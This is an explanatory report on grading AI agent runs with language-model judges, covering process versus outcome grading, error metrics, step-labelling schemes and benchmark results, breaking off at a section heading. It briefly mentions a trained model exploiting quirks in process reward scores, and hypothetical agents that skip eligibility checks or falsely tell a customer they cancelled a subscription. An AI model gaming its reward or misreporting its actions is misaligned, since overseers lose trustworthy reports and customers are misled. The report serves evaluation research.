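# Grading the steps of AI agents with language models: judge bias, evaluation error and the case for verifiable outcomes

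## Agents, their records and the ways to grade them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line, over several steps. Each run leaves a record, called a trajectory, of the messages, the model's stated reasoning, every tool call and whatever the tools returned. Developers have far more runs than they can read, so many of them ask a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, to grade the record, often step by step. It is an open question how reliable those grades are, and the answer matters in practice because developers can often use a simpler method, a program that tests the results of the agent's work.

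### A refund in six steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a small test world in which a customer of an online shop asks an agent for a refund. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply to the customer, making only claims that the earlier steps support. If the order is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case instead of paying. A step is one turn of the agent, usually one tool call or message, so a clean run takes six steps.

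There are three things to grade in this run. The reply is the text the customer receives. The end state is what the run left in the shop's systems, in this case a refund record with an amount. The steps are what the agent did to get there.

An agent can reach the right outcome through faulty steps. Suppose the item cost 100 euros and the policy allows a full refund. An agent that skips the eligibility check and pays 100 euros sends the same reply and leaves the same refund record as an agent that did everything in order, so a grader can find the fault only by looking at the steps. Mohammadi deliberately made the payment tool allow the unchecked refund, reasoning that a real payment system would pay out too.

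If a 10% restocking fee also applies, the authorised refund is 90 euros. The agent might run the check, ignore the result and pay 100 euros. The error is then visible in the refund record, but whether it is also visible in the reply depends on which amount the agent quotes. In another run, the agent might make every tool call correctly and pay the right amount, so that the only error is in its reply, where it tells the customer that it also cancelled a subscription it never touched.

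In this literature, "outcome" can mean either the agent's reply or the end state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the second meaning. In its example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Mohammadi's "outcome judge", by contrast, reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It receives the same text whether or not the agent checked eligibility for the refund, so its verdict cannot reflect the difference.

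### Two separate choices

Anyone who sets up a grading scheme makes two independent choices, what to grade (the process or the outcome) and who or what grades it (a model, a program or a person). People tend to assume that process grading means a model reading the trajectory and outcome grading means a program running a test, but the refund gives an example of every combination.

| Grader | Outcome | Process |
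|---|---|---|
| Model | An LLM judge reads the request and the reply and decides whether the case looks resolved | An LLM judge reads every step and names the first one that broke the procedure |
| Program | A query tests whether the database holds a refund of the authorised amount | A script walks through the recorded calls and flags any refund without an earlier eligibility check |
| Person | A support manager reads the reply and rates it | Two experts label each step as helpful, neutral or harmful |

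Researchers have built graders of all six kinds. Mohammadi ran a reply-only judge and a step judge on the same model, alongside a checker with eight fixed rules about order, amounts and identity. This checker is a trace check, meaning a program that tests the recorded steps. An outcome check is a program that tests the end state or the final answer. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two human experts independently label each of 8,509 agent steps as +1, 0 or −1. In the older practice of voting on chat answers, people say only which result they prefer.

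A model can also grade the end state if it is able to inspect it. An LLM judge with its own tools, called an agentic judge, could query the refund table before deciding. A program's grade for the process is only as sensible as the rule it applies. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's tool calls with a reference list and gives separate marks for, among other things, choosing the right tools and calling them in the right sequence. The sequence mark compares the two lists position by position. An agent that looks up the order twice and then carries on correctly therefore gets full marks for tool choice but only two out of six for sequence, because every later call is one place too late.

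In practice, evaluations often combine several of these ways of grading. Anthropic gives the example of a refund task with three graders. A program confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund was processed. A second check requires the agent to have made tool calls that verify the customer's identity and refund no more than 100. A model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and based its reply on the policy it had fetched. A team can require a run to pass every grader, or it can add up weighted scores and set a passing threshold.

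### Counting a grader's mistakes

Suppose a judge grades 100 refund runs, and careful reviewers have already established that 70 are sound and 30 faulty. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound runs | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Faulty runs | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The nine faulty runs that the judge passed are wrong passes, and the seven sound runs that it rejected are wrong fails. The judge wrongly passes 30% of faulty runs and wrongly fails 10% of sound runs. It agrees with the reviewers on the other 84.

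Precision is the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct. Recall is the share of the actual cases of that kind that the judge finds. For faults, precision is 21 out of 28, or 75%, and recall is 21 out of 30, or 70%. For sound runs, the same judge in the same table has a precision of 63 out of 72, about 88%, and a recall of 90%.

Papers differ in which verdict they call "positive", which causes confusion. Mohammadi counts a detected fault as positive, so a false positive there is a wrong fail. In papers that count success as positive, a false positive is a wrong pass. The rest of this report uses "wrong pass" and "wrong fail" for findings from both kinds of paper, and states which class each precision or recall figure refers to.

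A judge can easily get high recall by flagging almost every run. One small judge in Mohammadi's experiments found 99% of the faulty runs, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs it read, including all 100 clean ones.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common faults are. If the judge in the table kept its two error rates but graded 1,000 runs of which only 50 were faulty, it would flag 35 of the faulty runs and 95 sound ones, and its precision on faults would drop from 75% to 27%. Mohammadi did the same calculation for the reply-only judge, which had flagged a third of the clean runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

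Raw agreement needs a correction too, since two graders who both pass most runs will agree often without looking. Cohen's kappa removes what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the reviewers call 70% of runs sound and the judge passes 72%. If the judge passed 72% of runs at random, it would agree with the reviewers on 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28 of them, or 58.8%. The observed agreement is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A judge that passed every run would agree with the reviewers on 70% of them but have a kappa of zero. In a real case, the two experts who labelled each run for Fan and colleagues agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%.

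### Where the practice came from

Step grading by models grew out of two earlier lines of work. The figures from both are for models that developers have long since replaced.

One line of research on model judges began with chat answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters in comparing two chatbots' answers to the same question. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The result gave model judges credibility, but the study covered only preferences between texts and included no tool use or agent steps.

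In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave models more than 16,000 real web interfaces to use as tools. Because a task may have endlessly many correct solutions, they could not write down a single one to grade against. Instead, they had ChatGPT read each run and return pass, fail or unsure, took at least four verdicts and kept the majority. Human annotators agreed with the pass verdicts 87.1% of the time, and with ChatGPT's choice of the better of two runs 80.3% of the time. Later papers often repeat the 87.1% figure, but it needs some care because it covers whole runs and a pass did not always mean that the agent had done the task. Under the written rules, an agent that tried every tool, learned nothing useful and gave up also passed.

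Even then, agreement with human verdicts depended on the choice of judge. *AnyTool* (2024) reported that, on one subset of the same tasks, GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones 96.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5's. Verma and colleagues criticize ToolLLM and its successors for reporting judge reliability as a single aggregate figure on a small sample, without varying task difficulty.

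The other line of work comes from mathematics, where researchers graded solutions in order to train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, so a program could check every final answer. For process feedback, annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The two kinds of feedback led to nearly the same share of wrong final answers, 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback in the simplest comparison.

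The two training methods differed in the quality of the working. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained only on final answers had at least one bad step, against 3.8% for the best process-trained model. Both percentages are uncertain, and the first ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both raters had to spot a mistake or just one. Uesato and colleagues also found that a grader trained only on final answers could learn to recognise good steps, and that training a model against this grader cut the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%.

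In 2023, Lightman and colleagues then collected a far larger set of human labels, covering about 800,000 steps, and found that step-level feedback trains better graders than outcome-level feedback. This work produced process reward models, which are trained to score single steps. Researchers have since applied them to agents, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is much less clear for agents than in mathematics whether a single action was correct.

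### Why people want grades for steps

An outcome check shows that a run failed but not where, which an engineer needs to know to fix the agent. In the data of Fan and colleagues, failed runs on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, averaged about 16 agent steps, and the experts judged 47% of those steps correct. They also judged 8% of the steps in successful runs incorrect, and an outcome check would miss those errors.

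If an agent in training is rewarded only at the end of a run, every step in a successful run gets the same credit, including the pointless ones, and every step in a failed run shares the blame. Grading each step assigns credit more accurately and can also help pick the best of several finished runs. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models, which score individual steps, improve credit assignment, but it argues against relying on them as the main reward because the trained model can learn to exploit quirks in the scores without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* still rewards individual steps but replaces the learned grader with program checks derived from the declared input and output types of each operation. This avoids the exploitable judge, but the checks cover only what a type declaration can express.

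Some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email or deleting the wrong file, whereas a solver that makes a mathematical mistake can go back a line. This is why Fan and colleagues treat step-level checking as more pressing for tool use than for mathematics. An outcome check runs after the fact, so if the agent pays out on an order that belongs to somebody else, the money is gone before the check reads the database. A grader that runs before the payment call could stop it, but would also delay an honest customer's refund each time it wrongly failed a sound step.

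## What counts as a good step

Whether a step is good depends on the rule chosen to judge it. Some steps, such as refunding the wrong customer's order, are bad under any reasonable rule. But published labelling schemes differ in how they treat searches, double-checks, mistakes and the steps that fix them. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents software for labelling agent runs by hand, observes that researchers often build their own schemes because they ask different questions about the steps.

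### Three labels and a rule about errors

Fan and colleagues label each step +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool, narrowing down the answer or correcting an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as a plan that adds nothing new or a request to a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking the policy, and repeating a failed action without a real change of approach. They included the 0 label because an agent often can't know how a system behaves until it tries, and they did not want to penalise necessary trial and error.

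Their error-propagation rule also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong one, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a subtask that the mistake does not affect.

Take an invented run in which a customer has two orders, a kettle and a toaster, and wants a refund for the kettle.

| Step | What the agent does | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer's identity | +1 | +1 |
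| 2 | Looks up the toaster order by mistake | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Reads the refund policy for toasters | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Checks whether the toaster order is eligible | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | Notices the mix-up and looks up the kettle order | +1 | +1 |
| 6–9 | Reads the kettle policy, checks eligibility, refunds, replies | +1 each | +1 each |

Eight of the nine steps are correct without the rule and six with it. Steps 3 and 4 would be sensible if someone had asked about the toaster, but nobody had. If the agent had never noticed its mistake and had refunded the toaster, the run would have taken six steps. A grader judging each step on its own could then mark five of the six correct, but under the rule only the identity check would be correct. The first error is at step 2 with or without the rule.

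Fan and colleagues adopted the rule so that competent work on the wrong problem would earn no credit, and so that annotators would have a definite answer for steps like 3 and 4. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They grade agents that operate websites, using a list of criteria for each task, designed so that an agent does not lose points again on later criteria for one early error. The first choice suits someone training an agent, who would not want to reward steps 3 and 4, while the second suits an engineer counting separate faults, who would want to see one fault in this run rather than three.

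Fan and colleagues tested whether the rule is useful. They had models label the steps of eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, and used the labels to help pick the best attempt. Dropping the rule cut the share of correct answers from 64.2% to 50.9% with the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as grader, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.2. They conclude that the rule helps if the grader can reliably recognise a chain of errors. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. All the percentages fit a test of 53 questions, which would make the differences seven, three and two questions.

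### Where the definitions run out

Suppose the agent searches for orders under the customer's email address and finds none. Reducing uncertainty earns +1, and the search has shown that the order must be under another address. But a grader could just as reasonably decide that the search achieved little and give it 0. Fan and colleagues instruct model graders to judge a step by what the agent knew at the time, without hindsight. But they also note that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance from whether the agent ever uses what it found. A grader who follows this rule therefore lacks some of the evidence needed to choose between 0 and +1. *TrajAudit* (2026), which deals with coding agents, is more lenient about exploration. Its annotators mark an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so the agent can test a wrong hypothesis without being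 marked down for it.

A redundant check is hard to grade. Suppose the agent confirms that the order is eligible, then runs the same check again before paying. Fan and colleagues define redundant restatements as 0, but their discussion of common grading errors assigns −1 to redundant attempts that waste effort, so a grader could defend either label from the same paper. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts redundant steps in successful coding runs in a separate category, which includes rereading an already inspected file. The strictest treatment is in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), which counts any unnecessary call after the agent has completed a reference list as an error.

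How much redundancy matters depends on who is judging the run and what the repeated step does. *Annotrace* describes a run that reached the right answer after eight wasted search cycles, which would matter more to the person paying for the searches than to the person who wanted the answer. Repeating a refund also does harm that repeating an eligibility check doesn't. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates steps that change the environment from steps that don't. In its analysis of τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Few of the schemes described here make this distinction when assigning labels.

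In the kettle run, the agent made a wrong lookup and later corrected it. Fan and colleagues rule out hindsight in grading. Under their scheme the wrong lookup keeps its −1, although it did no lasting harm, and the agent earns +1 for correcting it. Li and colleagues use hindsight, starting from the run's result. If the run passes all its tests, they label a bad patch that the agent later overwrote "trial and error", a step that did not contribute. If the run fails, their annotators trace back from the failing test to the earliest decision that triggered the failure.

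An agent can also do everything right and still get stuck. For example, it may find the product it was asked to add to the basket, but the site then requires a login that the user never supplied. Rosset and colleagues give this run full marks for process and fail it on outcome. Fan and colleagues would give the blocked attempt a 0, as an unavoidable external failure. Li and colleagues blame the agent for an external failure only if it could have avoided the obstacle, and their annotators enter the environment to check whether it could. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removes runs that failed because of infrastructure errors before labelling. Deciding what the agent could have controlled also takes judgement. Rosset and colleagues, for instance, deduct points from an agent that gives up after a single failed attempt.

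Finally, an agent may take an unusual route that works, such as finding an order by the customer's phone number instead of the expected order number. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a labelling protocol for customer-service agents, treats the two lookups as the same action if they have the same immediate goal, output, effect and preconditions, even if the tool or wording differs. Many automatic scores, however, depend on which tool the agent chose.

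### Scoring against a reference sequence

One way to avoid arguments about labels is to score the agent's calls against a reference list, as Verma and colleagues do. Three of their formulas matter here:

sequence score = (number of positions where the agent's call and the expected call use the same tool) / (number of expected calls)

tool-selection score = 1 − (extra tools + missing tools) / (number of expected tools), with a minimum of 0

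coverage = (expected tools that the agent used) / (number of expected tools)

Tool selection and coverage ignore order and count each tool once, however often the agent used it.

Suppose the expected calls are A, B, C and the agent makes a harmless extra lookup first, so that its calls are X, A, B, C. The comparison pairs X with A, A with B, and B with C. Nothing matches, so the sequence score is 0, even though the agent did A, B and C in the right order. There is one extra tool and none missing, so tool selection is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Coverage is 1, because the agent used all three expected tools.

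The formulas give some odd rankings when applied to other runs:

| Agent's calls | Sequence | Tool selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A, B, C | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A, B, C, X | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The same lookup reduces the sequence score to zero if it comes at the start of the run and has no effect if it comes at the end. An agent that does every step in reverse order gets 0.33, because B is still in the middle. An agent that stops after one call also gets 0.33, which is a higher sequence score than that of the agent that made the lookup first and then finished the job.

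A more tolerant formula could look for A, B and C in that order and allow extra calls. It would give X, A, B, C full marks whether X was harmless or a payment to the wrong person. To tell these cases apart, someone has to decide which extra calls are harmless, and the reference list was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

Verma and colleagues used a fixed formula because they needed a reproducible standard for more than 300,000 evaluations and did not want another model to supply it. They also had a person check 120 records. In nine cases where the person and the formula disagreed about tool selection, the agent had used an equivalent tool or made an extra call that the person found defensible. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer can't recognise equivalent tools.

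Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers, advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. It suggests a looser check, such as an LLM judge that decides whether the steps solved the problem safely. Requiring a strict order is still reasonable when the order matters, such as verifying identity before paying. Checking the trace for that one rule is enough, and the agent can look up anything between the two steps.

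### When the written policy has two readings

A grader could also ignore reference sequences and judge each step against the agent's written policy. Fan and colleagues give −1 to any breach of policy. Grading by policy works only if the policy determines what the agent should have done. Cao (2026) tested that assumption in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* by examining τ²-Bench's policies clause by clause and then reading failed runs. In seven of the 50 airline tasks, a competent agent could justify more than one course of action from the policy, but the answer key accepted only one.

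The difficulty in Tasks 32 and 45 comes from two policy clauses: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." A customer with a basic economy ticket might therefore be able to upgrade to economy and then change the flight, but the policy does not state whether the upgrade lifts the restriction. The answer key required the agent to use this workaround in Task 32 but to refuse in Task 45.

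The maintainers revised all seven tasks in a later release, τ³-bench, without changing the policy. The simulated customer in Task 32 now explicitly asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent should comply. The customer in Task 45 now rejects any upgrade, and the agent should refuse the flight change. The two customers want different things, so these answers conflict less than Cao suggests in calling them opposite answers under the same clause. Cao proposes that an agent should not suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly requests it, and this rule would produce both answers. But the policy does not contain the rule, so a grader who has only the policy can't apply it.

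In task 27, the grade depends on how one clause is read. The customer complains about a delayed flight, and the agent may offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original key called for a $150 certificate and no change to the reservation. In one run, GPT-5 took the clause to mean that a change had to come first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. It took both actions in the key but scored zero because the flight change left the database in the wrong state. None of the 12 runs by three models passed. The maintainers reversed the key in τ³-bench, so the agent must now withhold the certificate. Some of the original runs had failed for withholding it.

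A step grader faces the same problem. If the upgrade in Task 45 breaks the policy, the upgrade gets −1, and the flight change that follows also gets −1 under the error-propagation rule. If the policy permits the upgrade, both steps get +1.

The three models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven ambiguous tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5 had the largest difference, 32% against 65%. Part of the difference comes from how the tasks were selected, because Cao confirmed a loophole only on tasks where at least one run had failed. The sample is also small, with only 28 runs per model on the seven tasks. Ambiguity does not always affect scores. Cao also found two gaps in the retail policy, but the retail tools reject the disputed calls, so agents could not act on different readings of the policy.

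Cao's seven tasks do not include outright errors in the answer key, where no reading of the policy supports the expected action. The airline page of Princeton's *Benchmark* lists 24 of the original τ-bench's 50 airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong keys, keys that contradict the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-Bench flight-booking task by finding a loophole that gave the customer a better solution. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

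### Correct labels, misleading totals

Step scores can mislead even when every label is right. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten-step task and both fail. The weaker one takes two correct steps, makes a mistake and gives up, so 67% of its steps are correct. The stronger one takes eight correct steps, makes a mistake at the ninth and carries on for seven more steps that all depend on it. It came much closer to finishing, but only 50% of its steps are correct, and it has eight wrong steps to the other agent's one. If each step were graded on its own, the stronger agent could score as high as 94%. The error-propagation rule makes labels more consistent, but it also lowers the scores of agents that keep working after a mistake.

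Of the five agents in Fan and colleagues' data, the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. They attribute this to its tendency to stop early on difficult tasks, before it made more errors.

The test environment can also end runs early. In BFCL, a set of tool-calling tasks, a round ends as soon as the agent sends a message without a tool call. Failed runs there averaged 9.6 steps, compared with 11.5 for successful runs, and 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. In GAIA, where agents can keep searching, failed runs were almost twice as long as successful ones, and only 27% of the steps in failed runs were correct. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the stopping rule explains at most part of the gap, but this rule is a reason not to compare the percentage of correct steps across benchmarks.

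Counting correct steps instead of taking a percentage has the reverse problem, because it favours agents that add unnecessary steps. When Fan and colleagues used step labels to choose among eight attempts at the same GAIA question, the percentage worked better than the count with all five models they tried.

For fairer comparisons, they recommend first-error accuracy, which measures how often a grader finds the first wrong step in a run. This removes the effect of run length when comparing graders, but it does not score agents. To compare the two agents in the example, one could report that both failed, the first agent making its first mistake at step 3 and the second at step 9.

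### A bad judge or a missing standard

Critics of step grading may object that judges apply a clear standard badly, or that there is no agreed standard to apply. If the procedure requires an eligibility check and the judge passes a payment the agent made without one, the judge is wrong, and a better model or prompt might fix the error. If the judge gives 0 to the empty email search and the human label is +1, a better model may not help, because someone first has to decide how to score an empty search.

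A judge's agreement with human labels depends on both the judge's accuracy and how clearly the labels are defined. Some of the common grading errors that Fan and colleagues list are clearly the judge's, such as overlooking a small policy breach in a long text or marking a correct step wrong because of an imagined constraint. They also list confusion over whether exploration deserves +1, 0 or −1, which stems at least partly from the definitions.

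Labellers can settle doubtful cases by convention, but the convention affects judges' measured error rates. Li and colleagues told annotators to mark an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect and to note the ambiguity. This keeps the labels consistent. It also means that passing such a patch counts as an error by the judge, even though the annotators were unsure about the step.

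## How accurately models grade steps

When Fan and colleagues tested 20 model judges on their 8,509 human-labelled steps, the best judge agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps but found the first wrong step in only 65.8% of runs. Other studies report anything from near-perfect detection to results no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from how researchers built their tests, including how many steps were faulty, what the judge could see and whether someone had planted the faults.

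### Agreement with human labels

Each judge read a complete run and labelled every step +1, 0 or −1. The 1,000 runs included 250 each from GAIA, BFCL, τ²-Bench and HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several encyclopedia lookups to answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Step labels matched | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
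| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Going by the published step counts, a grader that marked every step correct would match roughly 63% of the labels, and eight of the 20 judges did worse than that. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct, only two judges clearly beat that baseline. A separate group of people labelled 100 of the runs from scratch and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the best judge comes close to a human labeller.

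Finding the first error is harder. The best judge got it wrong in about a third of runs, even with credit for flagging nothing in runs without errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and that the later errors are easier to notice than to trace back to their source.

The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also gave +1 too often, the Qwen model more so. The judges had the most difficulty with neutral steps, which they struggled to tell from wrong steps and often marked correct. Some of these errors may come from unfamiliarity with the labelling rules. When the researchers trained a model on 800 of the runs and rewarded it for matching the labels, its agreement with the labels on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

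Agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a judge when faulty steps are rare. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, had people label 5,634 steps by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and only about 500 were wrong. The best judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. These figures imply that it labelled about 91% of all steps correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would also score about 91%. The notes to SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* warn about this. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept runs whose screenshots did not clearly show whether the agent had succeeded, so a judge would probably do better on ordinary runs.

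### Using step grades to choose

Step grades can be useful even if many of them are wrong. Fan and colleagues tested ways of using a judge to pick the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. The simplest was to take the first attempt that the judge believed had succeeded. Using the judge's step grades to choose among all the attempts it believed had succeeded gave more correct answers with all five judges. In the best case, with the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of correct answers rose from 56.6% to 64.2%.

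This is the clearest result in favour of process grades in these studies, but the numbers are small. Out of only about 53 questions, one judge gained four and two others gained one each. A Qwen3 model gained the most, eight questions, but it had started from only 35.9%. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without a judge, scored 49.1%, and the combined method clearly beat that with only two of the judges. For the three strongest judges, the share of steps marked correct was a slightly worse guide on its own than the outcome judgement, and the step grades helped only as a second criterion.

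*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill. A judge sees the run so far and two possible next actions, and has to pick the right one. Guessing would score 50%. On 984 such pairs, drawn from four sets of tool-use tasks, the best general-purpose model was Claude Haiku 4.5 with 75.1%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 74.4%. A model with only 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained for this task, reached 78.6%.

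The averages conceal a large difference between the four sets:

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% |
| Trained 4B model | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% |

The small model's lead comes entirely from BFCL. It had trained on other BFCL and ToolSandbox pairs from the same collection. Both large models beat it on the two sets it had not trained on. On BFCL the large models did worse than guessing, which suggests they systematically preferred the wrong action. In one example, a user wants files copied into another folder. The wrong action copies them directly, but the copy tool works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folder first. A judge that considers only what the user wants will pick the wrong action.

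The labels may also be part of the problem. For some of the BFCL pairs, a model identified the wrong action and wrote the correction. Three models then voted on whether the correction was better. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were later among the judges tested. People agreed with the filtered labels in 96 of 100 sampled cases, but the sample came from the whole collection, so it is weak evidence about the BFCL labels in particular.

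Li and colleagues also used the judges to choose among eight options during real tasks. Judges that had scored high on the pairs improved the agent's results, but those that had scored below 50% often made the results worse.

### Verdicts on whole web runs

Step labels are expensive, and the first large test of judges on web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), used human answers about whole runs. It contains 1,302 runs by four models. Experts answered three questions about each run: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it went round in a loop.

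None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision in identifying successful runs. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It passed 83.1% of the successful runs.

The questions about side effects and loops are closer to process grading. Lù and colleagues give detailed results on them for one small judge, GPT-4o mini. It found only 46% of the loops, but 79% of the loops it reported were real. It also reported many side effects, of which only 7% were real. A loop shows up as repetition in the list of actions, but to recognise a side effect, a judge has to determine which actions the task required, and GPT-4o mini seems to have done this poorly.

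The AgentRewardBench paper, from April 2025, reports a precision of 52.5% for the NNetNav judge, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, but the project's leaderboard lists it at 83.8%. The leaderboard figure is exactly what the paper reports for the rule-based checks that came with the web tasks, and two of the entry's scores on individual task sets also match the rule-based results. The leaderboard entry is therefore probably mislabeled.

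These are old models, but a newer result on the same runs is not much higher. Wan and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter judge beats the rule-based checks by 9.5 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Adding that gain to the checks' 2025 score would put the new judge at about 76.6, compared with 75.9 in 2025 for GPT-4o, which is far more expensive to run.

### Grading against a strict program

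Verma and colleagues avoided human labels almost entirely. They wrote 3,808 tasks, each with a list of expected tool calls, and had five models propose calls. Six judges then gave each proposal 0, 0.5 or 1 for tool choice, arguments, sequence and coverage. The researchers compared these marks with the scores of a fixed program:

alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's mark|, averaged over the four marks and all tasks

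If the program gives 0.67 and the judge gives 1, the alignment is 0.67. A judge can therefore have high alignment without getting any mark exactly right.

Each task came in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Verma and colleagues report that on hard wordings, when the judges did not see the expected calls, all six reached 77–82% alignment, whatever their size. But alignment fell outside that range for some of the models being graded. It was 69–73% for the weakest model's calls and 83–85% for those of Llama 3.3 70B. The judges still performed similarly to one another, with each averaging between 78% and 80% over the five models whose calls they graded.

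Verma and colleagues call this a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The researchers told judges to start from full marks, and a judge that always gave full marks would have an alignment equal to the average score of the model it was grading. Alignment would then depend more on which model made the calls than on which judge graded them, as it does in the data. When the researchers changed the starting mark to 0.5, alignment rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models and by at most one point for the other three, so starting from full marks explains only some of the effect.

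The hard wordings may explain more. The researchers made these requests vaguer but left the expected calls unchanged. A judge, however capable, can't always work out from a vague request alone which calls the program checks for.

Showing the judges the expected calls as a reference helped only some of them. QwQ-32B, for example, rose from about 78% to 83% on hard wordings. But two of the most capable judges did worse with the reference across all wordings, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think these judges anchored on the reference and penalised reasonable alternatives. They tested this by giving two judges the expected calls from a completely different task. On medium and hard wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly the same with the wrong reference as with the right one. They take this as confirmation, but a judge that held the agent to another task's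 calls should have failed almost everything and agreed much less with the program. The result fits better with a judge that marks differently whenever its prompt contains a reference, regardless of what the reference contains.

The program's scoring is also strict. In the researchers' check of 120 records, one person agreed with the program on 92.7% of marks overall, but on only 82.5% of those for arguments, because the program penalises extra arguments that the tool allows. The ranking of the judges also depends on whether they are compared with the program or with the person. Given the reference, QwQ-32B agreed best with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the person and QwQ-32B came fourth.

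Few of the usual remedies helped. Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points, and changing the randomness of a judge's output made hardly any difference. A panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge. Asking for a separate mark on each criterion, rather than a free-form assessment, raised one judge's alignment by about 5 to 6 points. The gain was smaller for another judge, whose alignment fell slightly on hard wordings.

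### Finding the step that broke the run

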